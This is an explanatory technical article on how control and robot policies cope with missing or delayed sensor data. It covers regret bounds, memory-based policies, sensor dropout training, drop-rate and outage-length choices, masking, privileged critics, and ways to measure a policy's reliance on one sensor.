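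When a robot loses one of several sensors, this calculation applies to what the remaining sensors measure. A walking robot that loses its camera may still measure its tilt with an inertial unit, and if so, the error in its tilt estimate does not grow without bound. The thresholds assume linear dynamics, which is reasonable for small deviations from an upright posture. They do not help with a choice between distinct options, such as which of two trays to reach into.

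### Acting on the last known state

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2023) analyses such choices in a model with S possible states and A possible actions. A learner practises for K episodes of H steps each, with a reward of at most one per step. Each observation reveals the state exactly, but it may arrive late or never.

Here the policy needs only the last state it observed and the actions it has taken since. Earlier observations add nothing, because the next state depends only on the present state and action. Chen and colleagues call the last observed state and the actions since then the *augmented state*, for example "arm above the left tray, then down, then grip". With random delays, it also includes the number of steps since the last observation arrived. Starting from the observed state and applying the transition probabilities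 once for each action gives the belief about the present state. Since the policy always has the whole augmented state, the problem becomes an ordinary, fully observed one.

The difficulty is the number of lists. With 20 states and 5 actions, ten steps without an observation allow 20 × 5¹⁰ lists, or about 195 million. A learner does not have to try them all, because the same one-step transition probabilities apply to every list. Chen and colleagues used this to bound the *regret*, which is how much less total reward the learner collects over all episodes than the best policy with the same delays or losses. In the table, D is the longest delay plus one, λ is the lowest probability that an observation arrives, and the bounds omit constants, logarithms and smaller terms.

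| Setting | Bound on total regret | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delayed observations | min(H, D)^(5/2) × √(H³SAK) | Observations arrive in order; given the state and action, the delay does not depend on the next state |
| Missing observations | √(H³S²AK), times about 1/λ² if λ is small | Losses are independent and announced; arrival rate is known |
| Few missing observations | H⁴ × √(SAK) | As above, but λ must exceed 1 − 1/A by some margin and need not be known |

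All three bounds grow with the square root of K, so running four times as many episodes halves the bound on the average shortfall per episode. The factor 1/λ² arises because the learner needs two consecutive observations to see what an action did. If only one observation in ten arrives, the factor is about 100. With five actions, the last bound holds only if more than 80% of observations arrive.

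The conditions for missing observations exclude much of a typical loss specification, including silent losses, long outages and a lidar that fails more often in fog. Finding the best policy can also take far too much computation, even when every probability is known. Chen and colleagues cite a 2007 proof that planning with a constant delay is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

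### The reward lost with an observation

Low regret does not mean good performance, because the policy used for comparison lacks the same observations. For a single decision, the reward lost by not seeing the state is

Σ b(s) max r(s, a) − max Σ b(s) r(s, a)

where b(s) is the belief in state s, r(s, a) is the reward for action a in that state, the sums run over all states, and each maximum is over the actions. The first term lets the policy choose after seeing the state, and the second makes it choose one action for all states.

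Suppose the light at the junction is green 60% of the time, and the car earns 1 for driving through a green light, −10 for driving through a red one, and 0 for stopping. With a camera, the car can drive on green and stop on red, which earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on average. Without a camera, driving on would earn 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 on average, so the best choice is to stop and earn 0. Losing the camera therefore lowers the best possible average reward by 0.6. A well-trained policy accepts this loss and waits at the junction, while a badly trained one may run a red light.

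For a whole episode, Chen and colleagues sum this quantity over all steps and add a second term for how much the histories under the best delayed policy differ from those under the best policy without delay. The loss is zero if each state and action fully determine the next state, because the policy can then compute the current state from the last observation. It can be large if the belief is spread over many states that call for different actions.

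However, their bound uses only the immediate reward. If the right action brings a reward only at the next step, both terms can be zero while the true loss is not. A safer version replaces r(s, a) with the total future reward that a fully informed policy would earn after taking action a in state s. It averages the result over the histories of a policy that always picks the action with the highest expected value of this total, and it needs no second term.

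The loss need not grow smoothly with the delay. Chen and colleagues construct a case in which a delay of d steps does not reduce the reward, but a delay of d + 1 steps halves it. In the example of the robot arm and its two trays, suppose the part stays where it is and the arm must reach into one tray at step 4. The only reward in the episode is 1 for reaching into the correct tray.

If images arrive three steps late, the image from step 1 arrives at step 4. The part has not moved in the meantime, so the arm always picks the correct tray. If images arrive four steps late, the first one arrives at step 5, which is too late, and the arm has to guess. It then earns 0.5 on average, and no policy can do better. A test with a three-step delay would not reveal this drop. To choose which delays to test, engineers need to know when each decision must be made and when the information for it first becomes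 available.

Chen and colleagues also report losses from a simulated process with 20 states, but these are weak evidence. One of its five actions is best in every state, so an optimal policy loses nothing by not seeing the state, and the reported losses must have another cause.

### What memory adds

A policy without memory loses everything a sensor measured as soon as that sensor stops. A policy with memory can still use the last camera image, speeds inferred from earlier images, and a record of its own movements since. A network with memory can learn to approximate the augmented state from this information. It cannot account for events after the loss that no other sensor detects, such as someone moving the cup the robot was about to grasp.

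A network can be given memory by feeding it several past frames at once or by making it *recurrent*, so that it passes a list of numbers from each step to the next. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) compared the two methods on Atari games. In its "flickering" version of Pong, each screen was blank with probability 0.5. The recurrent network learned to play well from one screen at a time, even though a single screen doesn't show how fast the ball is moving. An ordinary network that received the last ten screens also learned to play well.

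They also trained both kinds of network on nine games with intact screens and then made the screens flicker. Both scored much lower, but the recurrent networks kept more of their original scores. When the screens also flickered during training, recurrence had no systematic advantage over stacked frames. These experiments tested short gaps, since the chance of ten blank screens in a row was about one in a thousand.

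*World Models Under Asynchronous Sensor Observations* (Anand, Anand and Vishe, 2026) tested a longer blackout. The researchers trained transformers as *world models*, which predict the next observation from past observations and actions, on three simulated walking and running robots. All measurements then stopped for 50 steps, and the models continued from their own predictions and the known actions. At the end, the squared error for the body's velocity, which had been among the least frequently updated quantities, was 71 to 89% lower than with the last measurement held constant. The simulators add no random disturbances, which is the favourable case in the analysis by Chen and colleagues. Predictions for a real robot on uneven ground would probably become inaccurate sooner.

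Anand and colleagues also gave some models the time until each sensor's next measurement. If the schedule does not depend on the state, this information cannot improve a prediction of the state, and they found no measurable benefit. The schedule did help in a system where each new measurement also released a waiting motor command. There, two otherwise identical runs diverged when their schedules differed, and the models reproduced 80% of the divergence with the schedule and 33% without it. So a forecast of when a crashed lidar driver will restart does not help a car estimate where it is now, but it could help the car decide whether to wait.

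Sometimes the remaining inputs contain nearly everything the task requires. *Success in Humanoid Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observation* (2025) trained policies for a simulated humanoid, each missing one group of inputs. Late in training, the policies scored about 3,700 without velocities, 4,200 without masses and inertias, and 5,000 without forces. TD3, a standard algorithm, scored 4,100 with all inputs. Removing an input cannot add information, so the scores above TD3's must come from differences in the training method. With two groups missing, the policies learned well if they still had velocities.

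Those inputs were absent from the start, so the experiment does not show how a policy reacts to a sudden loss. But it suggests that training a separate policy that never has the sensor can give an estimate of the limit for machines too complex for a formula. Its score is a lower bound on what is possible, since a better policy may exist. If a policy trained with all sensors scores far below that bound when the sensor fails, better training could close at least that gap.

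*Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) reports another case in which missing observations lowered success rates only slightly. On five hard simulated manipulation tasks, one version of its policy succeeded in 54% of trials with full observations, 48% when the probability of observations going missing was 0.35, and 46% when it was 0.7. That probability applies to each trial and does not specify how long the gaps lasted, so these results cannot be compared with results for a blackout of known length.

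Jiang and colleagues permanently removed cameras partway through simulated kitchen tasks, in scenes that the policy could solve with all its cameras. The policy, a version of GR00T, had been trained with cameras missing and could also receive predicted images. On pick-and-place tasks, it still succeeded in 62 to 67% of those scenes after losing every camera except the one on the wrist. After losing all cameras, it succeeded in only 5% if the loss came 30% of the way through the task, and in 17% if it came at 60%. Operating small appliances was less affected, with 31 to 53% success after the loss of all cameras, perhaps because an appliance stays where it was when the cameras were removed.

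These scores, too, are lower bounds on what is possible. When the wrist camera still worked, a world model predicted the missing outside views from the wrist images and the robot's actions, which raised the average score by about 0.1 after an early loss. When every camera was lost, the only prediction available was a short extrapolation of the last frames, which did not raise the score.

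## Training with sensors removed at random

If a policy performs far below what its remaining sensors allow, different training may close the gap. The usual method, sensor dropout, takes only a few lines of code, but the result depends on how often and for how long sensors are removed, and on what the network receives in their place.

### From single neurons to whole sensors

Sensor dropout is based on *dropout*, which Nitish Srivastava, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2014. Dropout sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero at every training step, so no unit can depend on any other particular unit. This makes the network less likely to memorise its training data, but does little to prepare it for the failure of a camera, which removes all of its features at once. If a camera has 1,000 features and each drops out independently with probability 0.5, they will practically never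 all drop out at the same step.

Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to whole modalities in *ModDrop*. Their network recognised gestures from video of each hand, upper-body joint positions and sound. Ideally, training would minimise the total loss over every combination of modalities, but the number of combinations doubles with each added modality. They instead dropped each modality from each training example with a probability of 10%, so each example trained the network on one random combination. Before that, they trained a separate network for each modality and initialised the fusion layers to average the networks' predictions, which further training could improve on.

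The table gives the share of gestures classified correctly. Both versions used ordinary dropout on their inputs, so the difference comes from removing whole modalities.

| Missing input | Without ModDrop | With ModDrop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Sound | 84.1% | 92.6% |
| Body-joint positions | 38.4% | 92.8% |
| Video of both hands | 53.1% | 73.3% |

ModDrop made losing the joint positions a minor problem instead of a severe one, without reducing accuracy when all inputs were present. The hand videos remained hard to replace, probably because no other input shows the fingers. When a modality was corrupted with noise instead of removed, ModDrop improved accuracy by less than one percentage point.

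Neverova and colleagues also showed that, in a simplified one-layer network, dropping modalities adds a term to the loss that contains products of weights from different modalities. If two inputs tend to rise and fall together, this term favours giving their weights the same sign. In the two-sensor car, it would favour weights of 0.5 and 0.5 over the dangerous split of 1.5 and −0.5.

### The Sensor Dropout algorithm

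Liu and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning and named it Sensor Dropout. They left out the separate pretraining because a reinforcement-learning policy generates its own training data. A camera policy and a laser policy would drive differently, encounter different situations and end up optimised for different inputs. With M sensors, each training pass works as follows:

1. Draw one of the 2^M − 1 non-empty subsets of sensors. (Independent draws for each sensor would sometimes remove all of them.)
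2. Multiply the features of every sensor outside the subset by zero.
3. Multiply the remaining features by the total number of features divided by the number that remain.
4. Compute the action and update the network with the usual reinforcement-learning loss plus an auxiliary loss.

The auxiliary loss pulls together the actions that the policy takes with different subsets:

auxiliary loss = λ × Σ (action with the drawn subset − action with the best subset)²

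The sum runs over a batch of recorded situations, and λ sets the strength of the pull. To find the best subset, the algorithm uses the *critic*, a second network that estimates how much future reward an action will bring. The subset whose actions get the highest estimates over the batch becomes the target for the others.

Three sensors have seven non-empty subsets. If all seven are equally likely, each sensor is present in four of seven draws, but all three are present in only one. The policy's normal operating condition, with the complete set, therefore makes up only 14% of its training. With the 12 data streams of a well-equipped car, uniform sampling would select the complete set once in 4,095 draws. The algorithm accepts any probabilities, so engineers can give the complete set a large share and divide the rest among the sensor losses listed in their specification.

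The two-sensor car shows why the rescaling in step 3 is needed. Suppose the readings are exact and training uses the camera alone, the lidar alone and both together equally often. The car steers correctly when the weights of the working sensors add up to 1. Without rescaling, each weight would have to be 1 for the single-sensor cases and the two would have to add up to 1 when both sensors work, which is impossible. Weights of two thirds give the smallest squared error, but the car then steers a third too strongly with both sensors and a third too weakly with one. Rescaling doubles the reading of a sensor that is working alone, so the car steers correctly in all three cases with weights of 0.5.

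This scaling works well in the two-sensor example because each sensor supplies one number. In the racing car of Liu and colleagues, images make up 87.9% of the features. Removing them multiplies all the others by 1 / (1 − 0.879), or about 8.3, so a speed feature that normally enters the network as 0.5 enters as 4.1. The factor would be right if every feature contributed about equally to the next layer, which seems unlikely for hundreds of image features and ten carefully chosen motion readings. The network can learn to handle the large values, but the software has to apply the same factor in operation, and it can do so only if it receives a signal that the images are missing.

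### Why a good average can hide a weak spot

Leaving the auxiliary loss aside, sensor dropout maximises an average:

J(θ) = Σ p(c) J_c(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights, p(c) is the probability of drawing subset c, and J_c(θ) is the expected total reward when only the sensors in c work. An average can be high even if one of its terms is very low. Suppose training draws the complete set and three single losses equally often, and it could arrive at either of these policies:

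| | All sensors | No camera | No radar | No lidar | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy A | 100 | 95 | 95 | 20 | 77.5 |
| Policy B | 80 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 76.3 |

Policy A scores higher on the training objective, although it is nearly useless without lidar. To protect against the worst case, training must instead maximise the smallest J_c(θ) among the specified sensor losses.

In *Admissable*, Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026) built a training method around that objective. They describe an adversary that hides the most important reading, but searching for the most harmful loss works just as well for ordinary faults. The method removes one reading, such as a joint angle, for a whole episode. Every 5,000 steps, it measures the policy's score with each reading missing in turn, then sets each reading's probability of removal in proportion to one over that score. If the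 scores for three readings are 1,000, 1,000 and 100, the third has a ten-in-twelve chance of being removed.

They compared this with uniform draws on three simulated walking and hopping robots, with five training runs each. When the most harmful single reading was removed, the new method scored higher on all three robots, and its advantage was larger on robots with more readings, which ranged from 11 to 105. On the robot with 105 readings, the controller trained with uniform draws failed catastrophically when it lost one particular reading. The average score can easily obscure such a failure, since even a complete failure without one reading lowers the average over 105 losses by less than 1%.

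The method has a weakness when no other sensor can replace the missing one. A car cannot learn to see a traffic light's colour without a camera, so the score for camera loss would stay low and that case would be drawn nearly every time. Drawing each sensor loss according to the gap between its current score and an estimate of the best score possible without that sensor would avoid this.

### The racing experiments

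Liu and colleagues tested Sensor Dropout in TORCS, a racing simulator, on tracks without obstacles or other cars. They used two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and NAF, and drew each of the seven sensor subsets with equal probability. The networks learned much faster with Sensor Dropout than without it, but their final training scores were slightly lower.

The paper's most prominent result, a fall in performance loss from about 50% to 10%, comes from a test in which every sensor kept working but had Gaussian noise added to its readings. The comparison system consisted of three single-sensor policies and a controller that had learned to switch between them. Noise cut its score by 51.7%, to 7,300, while the policy with Sensor Dropout lost 9.8% and scored 22,900. The test did not measure performance with a missing sensor. It also cannot separate the effect of Sensor Dropout from that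 of fusion, because the comparison system never combined its sensors.

In a separate experiment, the researchers removed random sensors and rescaled the remaining features as in training, which corresponds to an announced loss. A fused policy trained without dropout performed poorly. Ordinary dropout helped somewhat, and Sensor Dropout helped more. Without Sensor Dropout, performance fell most when the images were removed, whereas the policy trained with it could still drive without images or laser, using only the ten motion readings.

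They also measured the variance of the commands across sensor subsets at the same moment. If it is large, the car jerks when a sensor drops out.

| Command and algorithm | No Sensor Dropout | Sensor Dropout | With auxiliary loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering, NAF | 0.118 | 0.082 | 0.014 |
| Steering, DDPG | 0.333 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Acceleration, NAF | 0.456 | 0.047 | 0.019 |
| Acceleration, DDPG | 0.571 | 0.043 | 0.014 |

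Sensor Dropout produced most of the reduction in variance between the commands from different sensor subsets in three of the four rows, and the auxiliary loss reduced it further. Low variance is desirable on an empty track, because each sensor provides most of the information needed to drive. It is the wrong goal when losing a sensor should make the car more cautious, and it could be dangerous at the traffic light that is green 60% of the time. The policy with a camera drives on green and stops on red. If driving counts as 1 and stopping as 0, the lidar-only action closest to it in squared error is 0.6, so the car would roll into the junction at 60% throttle regardless of the colour. The ordinary reward favours stopping, so the outcome depends on λ.

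### How often to remove a sensor

The drop rate must be high enough for the policy to practise operating without some sensors, but low enough for it to practise normal operation. In the most detailed test of this trade-off, *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for DIII-D, a ring-shaped fusion machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnets. The policy reads 114 magnetic sensors, of which 33 (29%) were out of service. In simulations without those 33 sensors, the researchers compared policies trained at four drop rates with a policy trained only for that set of failures.

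The specialised policy kept the plasma's boundary on average 3.4 cm from its target. The average error was 5.4 cm at a drop rate of 0.1 and 4.1 cm at 0.3. At 0.5 it fell to 3.9 cm, but that policy lost the intended configuration altogether for some target shapes. These failures showed up in the distance between the point where the boundary crosses itself and that point's target. The standard deviation of this distance was 1.6 cm at a rate of 0.3, 15.4 cm at 0.5 and 18.2 cm at 0.7. The researchers chose 0.3, which is close to the real share of broken sensors.

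Another experiment in the study weakens the case for any dropout here. The same network, trained with all sensors and tested on the same 33 losses, had an error of 4.0 cm and a spread of only 1.8 cm. These particular losses may have been easy to handle. The study also used just one training run per drop rate, so small differences could be due to chance.

When many sensors are dropped independently, the number that remain varies little between episodes. At a rate of 0.3, between 70 and 89 of the 114 sensors remain in about 95% of episodes, and the complete set practically never occurs. The policies trained at 0.5 and 0.7 did best with some working sensors switched off. Such an improvement means the drop rate was too high. Drawing a new rate for each episode, including zero, would train the policy on a wider range of sensor counts.

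Sensor dropout can improve a robot's performance even when no sensor fails. *SLA* (2026) trained a robot policy on 50 simulated tasks and removed the joint readings from 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training examples. Average success was 38.1, 79.2, 53.9, 61.9 and 56.7%, respectively. Without any removal, a policy can learn which command followed which posture in the demonstrations and make little use of the images. Removing the joint readings some of the time makes this shortcut unreliable. The uneven results suggest that chance plays some part, but removing 25% gave a much higher success rate than any other setting.

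Random dropout helped less in other systems. In *La-JEPA* (2026), training without camera dropout lowered success by 4.0 percentage points on a benchmark with altered conditions and made no difference on benchmarks that resembled the training data. Training without the 10% dropout of joint readings lowered success by one point. Dropping modalities at random during training made the two-armed robot of Shikada and colleagues fail many tasks even when every input was present.

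In *AquaJEPA*, Gazzaev, Gavrilov and Muravyov (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of sensor dropout on a simulated underwater robot. The robot has a camera, sonar and a Doppler velocity log, which measures its speed by sound. A network predicts the result of each possible command, and a planner picks the best command. Training removed the camera or sonar with probability 0.35 and, separately, the velocity log at the same rate. With the camera missing, the network's error in predicting changes of speed stayed at 0.0032, while the error of a version trained without camera and sonar dropout rose to 0.0088. A network that never used camera or sonar had an error of 0.0029, so the camera was hardly needed for this prediction. The increase to 0.0088 must have come mainly from the unfamiliar input, and sensor dropout can remove this kind of error.

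In closed-loop trials, however, the robot trained with sensor dropout reached its goal in 84 of 120 attempts, compared with 91 for the robot trained without it. Every attempt included three five-second outages of the velocity log, and only the robot trained with dropout had been trained for them. The trials did not include camera or sonar losses, so they do not show whether the smaller prediction error without a camera leads to better control.

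Published dropout rates for whole sensors mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.35, but few studies compare several rates. *MambaFusion*, a detector trained with a rate of 0.15, kept 87.9% of its overall detection score without its cameras and 79.7% without its lidar. Without a version trained at another rate, it is unclear how much of this robustness is due to the choice of 0.15.

### When to start removing sensors

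Engineers can start removing sensors at the first training step or wait until the policy works with all of them. Starting immediately is simpler and prevents the network from becoming dependent on one input. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), random removal from the start slowed early learning on six simulated navigation and driving tasks, but the final scores were as good or slightly better and varied less.

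Removing sensors during training can make it unstable. *SpikeOcc* (2026), a car-perception system, computes internal features for both complete and incomplete inputs. When training removed sensors from the start, the distance between the two sets of features fluctuated. *SpikeOcc* therefore trains in three stages, starting with complete inputs and gradually adding sensor failures. *RoboDreamer* (2026), which controls a humanoid robot, does not remove sensors during reinforcement learning, because severe sensor disturbances can make such training diverge. Instead, a teacher policy first learns to walk, and a student policy then learns to imitate it with parts of the student's observations missing.

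Liu and colleagues argue against starting sensor removal late in training, because the first missing inputs can push a fully trained policy into situations it was not trained on. If the training reward swings widely or collapses when removal begins, raising the drop rate more slowly is worth trying. If a policy does well with all sensors but stops improving when they are removed, removal may have started too late.

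### How long each loss should last

Drawing a new mask at every step is easy to program and prepares a policy well for single lost frames, but it prepares it poorly for long outages. With an independent drop rate of 0.3, a sensor is missing for all ten steps in only about one of every 170,000 ten-step windows. A policy with memory can therefore rely on the last reading during training, because a new one nearly always arrives soon.

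Sorokin et al. and Stahlhofen et al. instead keep one mask for a whole episode. This matches normal use of the fusion machine, where operators determine before each experiment which sensors are out and keep that list until the end. But the policy never trains on a sensor failing partway through an episode, and it never has earlier readings from the missing sensor to use. A robot trained this way may work well if it starts without a camera but stumble if the camera fails while it is moving.

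Training can simulate sensor losses that begin at a random moment and last for several steps. *CroSTAta* (2025) trained a robot-arm policy with images missing in this way. On a simulated cube-stacking task, this raised success with complete inputs from 64.7% to 71.3%. When tests removed the images for a random number of consecutive steps, the policy succeeded in 52.3% of trials, while two other network designs reached 42.3% and 37.7%. The other designs did not show the gain with complete inputs, so it seems to depend on how a network uses its history.

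Training on outages of realistic length is still uncommon. *MEMBOT* (2025), a policy with memory for intermittent observations, notes that most earlier work did not model outages that persist over time. A simple model of such outages needs only two probabilities per step: that a working stream fails and that a missing stream returns. If a missing stream returns with probability 0.1, outages last ten steps on average. For the stream to be missing 10% of the time, a working stream must then fail with probability 1/90. Both probabilities can be set from the loss specification, but outages that are rare and important may need extra training.

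### What to put in the gap, and whether to announce it

Missing sensor data is usually replaced with zeros, but what a zero means depends on where in the network it is inserted. Sorokin and colleagues first shift and scale every reading so that its average is zero. A zero then stands for an average value, which is less misleading than zero volts from a broken probe. *AquaJEPA* puts the zeros in place of the features that a sensor's encoder outputs, so the encoder's response to a black image doesn't matter. The deployed software must also replace the features. If it sends a black image through the encoder instead, the resulting features are generally not zero, and the policy receives input that never occurred in training. A policy with this mismatch can pass a simulated dropout test but fail when a sensor is physically unplugged.

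A network can also learn its own filler, a list of numbers that is adjusted during training and used in place of missing inputs. *Mask-aware inference with State-Space Models* (2026) compared three fillers on a task outside control, filling gaps in a depth map. The typical error was 1.415 m with zeros, 1.398 m with the average of the valid inputs and 1.383 m with a learned filler. The learned filler's 2% improvement over zeros hardly justifies much effort, at least when the network also receives the mask.

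Giving the policy the mask has a clear theoretical advantage. In the two-sensor car with correlated errors, the weights 1.5 and −0.5 were the most accurate with both sensors working. Sensor dropout with rescaling pushes both weights towards 0.5, which raises the typical error in normal operation by about 84%. A policy that receives the mask can avoid this increase by using 1.5 and −0.5 while both sensors work and putting a weight of 1 on the remaining sensor when one fails.

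The mask's advantage is harder to find in experiments. Gazzaev and colleagues hid the mask from their network but kept the zeros, and the prediction errors with missing sensors did not change. A whole block of zeros is probably easy to recognise without a mask. The policy of Sorokin and colleagues also receives no mask and must infer from the pattern of its inputs which sensors are missing. The mask should matter more for single readings whose true value can be zero.

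A mask can even do harm. Rasool and colleagues filled the holes in depth images with the nearest valid distance and trained a robot arm to pick up a cube. When the mask correctly marked the filled pixels, the policy largely ignored the depth image, including the valid pixels, and gained no measurable benefit from it. When the mask marked every pixel as valid, the policy used depth and improved by about ten percentage points, nearly as much as with a depth image that never had holes. Filled values can therefore be worth using if they are roughly right.

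Masks also depend on fault detection. If the mask was always correct in training, the policy was not trained on cases where a camera freezes but its mask entry stays at one. Engineers who expect undetected sensor failures can prepare the policy by sometimes removing or freezing a sensor during training while leaving its mask entry at one.

### What the critic should see

In reinforcement learning, the critic is used only during training, so it can receive data from every sensor and even exact values from the simulator. Meanwhile, the *actor*, the network that becomes the policy, trains with a sensor missing.

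At the traffic light, a critic without the camera has to learn the value of driving on from outcomes that are sometimes 1 and sometimes −10. A critic given the light's colour can learn both values exactly. The actor without the camera cannot distinguish the two cases, so its updates average them to −3.4, and it learns to stop. The critic still needs the actor's mask, because future reward depends on which sensors the actor will have, and complete data about the road does not include that.

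Sorokin and colleagues compared a critic given exact information about the plasma with one given only the policy's inputs. Without the extra information, the average reward fell from 0.415 to 0.375 and the error in the boundary's crossing point rose from 2.5 to 3.4 cm. They trained both versions without sensor dropout, so the result doesn't show how a better-informed critic interacts with random sensor removal.

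*Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) reports a much larger effect for failed thrusters. Giving only the critic information about which thrusters had failed raised the success rate of a policy without memory from 4.8% to 66.4%. The gain may not carry over to missing sensors, because the actor then loses information instead of thrust.

Engineers can find out how much a policy's training depends on such help by withdrawing it gradually. *Closed-Loop CO2 Storage Control With History-Based Reinforcement Learning and Latent Model-Based Adaptation* (2026) does this for a controller that manages underground carbon storage. The controller acts only on measurements from wells, but its critic starts with a full simulated map of the reservoir. Training hides a growing share of the map and clears the stored experience at each change. If learning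 becomes unstable or settles at a lower reward as the map disappears, the critic was relying on information that the well measurements do not replace.

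## Measuring and reducing reliance on one sensor

Ordinary training often produces a policy that relies on one sensor for nearly everything. Random sensor dropout does not adjust for this, because engineers fix the dropout rates in advance. If they know which sensor the policy relies on, they can drop it more often or slow the network's learning from it.

### Why one sensor comes to dominate

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, trained a network to recognise hand gestures from colour video and depth video. The network has one branch for each modality. Each branch makes its own prediction but also receives information from the other through fusion layers. To measure how much the colour branch gained from depth, the researchers replaced the depth information in those layers with its average over the training data:

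utilisation of depth = (accuracy with depth − accuracy without depth) / accuracy with depth

The result was 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for colour, so colour video added almost nothing once the network had depth.

Wu and colleagues explain this with a *greedy learner hypothesis*, in which a network comes to rely on the modality it learns from fastest and then stops learning from the others. To check this, they trained networks on two copies of the same modality. Neither copy had an advantage on average, whereas with two different modalities the imbalance tended to favour the same modality.

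The two-sensor car shows how this can happen. Suppose both sensors measure the car's offset exactly, but the camera reports it on a scale three times as large. Each training step changes a sensor's weight in proportion to the steering error times that sensor's reading, so if both weights start at zero, the camera's grows three times as fast as the lidar's. That weight also multiplies a reading three times as large, so the camera's contribution to the steering grows nine times as fast. Learning stops when the two contributions add up to the right command, with 90% coming from the camera and 10% from the lidar. The lidar's weight stays small because the camera's contribution removes most of the error that would have made it grow. If the camera then fails and the software fills in a zero, the car makes only a tenth of the correction it needs.

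*On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same effect for classifiers that sum the contributions of several modalities. Every encoder's update contains the same factor, the derivative of the loss with respect to the summed output. Once one modality makes the output correct, this factor is close to zero for every encoder. In a network that recognised events from sound and video, the video encoder ended up worse than one trained on video alone, even though the combined network was more accurate than either modality alone.

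The modality a network learns fastest may be the wrong one to rely on. Wu and colleagues used a dataset in which each digit appears as a grey image and as a coloured one. The colour predicts the digit almost perfectly in training but not in testing. A network given only the grey images scored 99%, while one given both scored 45%.

### Robots that rely on their own posture

In imitation learning, robot policies often rely most on the position of the robot's own joints or gripper, because they can use posture as a shortcut to predict the next command. Posture is also recorded as a few clean numbers, while the relevant change in the image may cover only a few pixels.

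Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, found that adding the gripper's pose to a camera policy lowered success on all eight simulated tasks, from an average of 72.6% to 62.8%. To find out when the added input hurt, they ran the camera-only policy on an assembly task and let the combined policy take over for ten steps at a time. The switch did noticeable harm when the motion was about to change, for example when the arm had to locate the base for the part it was holding, but little harm while the arm was moving steadily.

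Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained a real robot to put a pen into a holder on a table 80 cm high, then changed the table's height.

| Inputs in training and testing | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cameras and robot pose | 30/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Same, with random errors of up to 5 cm in the recorded height | 30/30 | 24/30 | 11/30 |
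| Cameras only | 30/30 | 30/30 | 17/30 |
| Cameras only, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |

The policy with pose had evidently learned the height at which to close its gripper. Leaving out the pose worked when the policy commanded movements relative to the gripper's current position and the cameras showed everything relevant to the task. A policy without pose has almost no other input to use if its cameras fail, so leaving out the pose replaces over-reliance on pose with over-reliance on the cameras.

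Removing proprioception can also reduce normal performance. In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) closed a robot's gripper too early, so that its proprioceptive readings matched a successful grasp although it wasn't holding the cup. The robot continued to the goal without the cup in 46 of 50 trials. With the proprioceptive readings set to zero, it did so in 17 and went back for the cup in the other 33. But in normal operation, zeroing those readings cut its success rate from 70% to 40%.

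A larger comparison found no general harm from proprioception. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical policies on 45 simulated kitchen tasks. The success rate was 54.6% without the robot's current pose and between 55.7% and 57.7% with it, depending on where in the network the pose entered. Only the largest of these gains was clearly distinguishable from chance. On 20 longer tasks, giving one design the last eight poses instead of one raised success from 28.2% to 39.0%. Most of that gain came from information about the robot's movement, since eight copies of the current pose reached only 30.8%.

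Training data may explain the difference between these studies. Zhao, Lu and colleagues kept the table at one height, and Lu and colleagues started the gripper from the same position every time. The kitchen simulator varies the room, the objects and the robot's starting configuration, so a memorised posture is less useful for predicting the next command.

Driving planners have a similar shortcut. A car's current speed predicts most of the next few seconds of a recorded drive, and Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* that planners that receive the speed early in the network can bypass the scene and "drive by inertia". Such a planner might barely react to an obstacle that its cameras show clearly.

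### Three ways to measure reliance

*Gradient ratios* compare how strongly training changes the parts of the network that serve each sensor. Wu and colleagues divide the squared size of each part's gradient by the squared size of its weights, add this up over all training steps and take the logarithm of the ratio between two parts. The calculation takes little enough computation to run throughout training, and across many networks its results followed much the same distribution as the utilisation rates. But gradients don't directly measure how much the finished policy relies on a sensor, since a small gradient could mean that the network has learned all it can from that sensor or that it has hardly begun.

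*Attention shares* add up the weight that a transformer gives to each sensor's tokens. They require no extra runs, but a token's effect also depends on its content and on what later layers do with the result. Suppose a policy gives 90% of its attention to a camera token with a value of 0.1 and 10% to a force token with a value of 2. The force sensor contributes 0.2 to the weighted sum, more than twice the camera's 0.09. Shares also depend on how many tokens each sensor has. If a policy gave equal weight to each of 300 image tokens and 2 joint tokens, the images would have a share of 99%.

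Experiments on trained networks confirm that the attention an input receives can differ from its effect on the output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention in language models often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different attention patterns could produce equivalent predictions. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) found that even the most attended item often had little effect on the output. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a network trained on a number theory problem gave almost no attention to the input with the largest causal effect. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) summarises a reply to this criticism, which is that the artificial attention patterns performed less reliably than the learned ones, so learned attention may still carry some information.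 Attention can suggest which sensor to test first, but it cannot show that a policy depends on that sensor.

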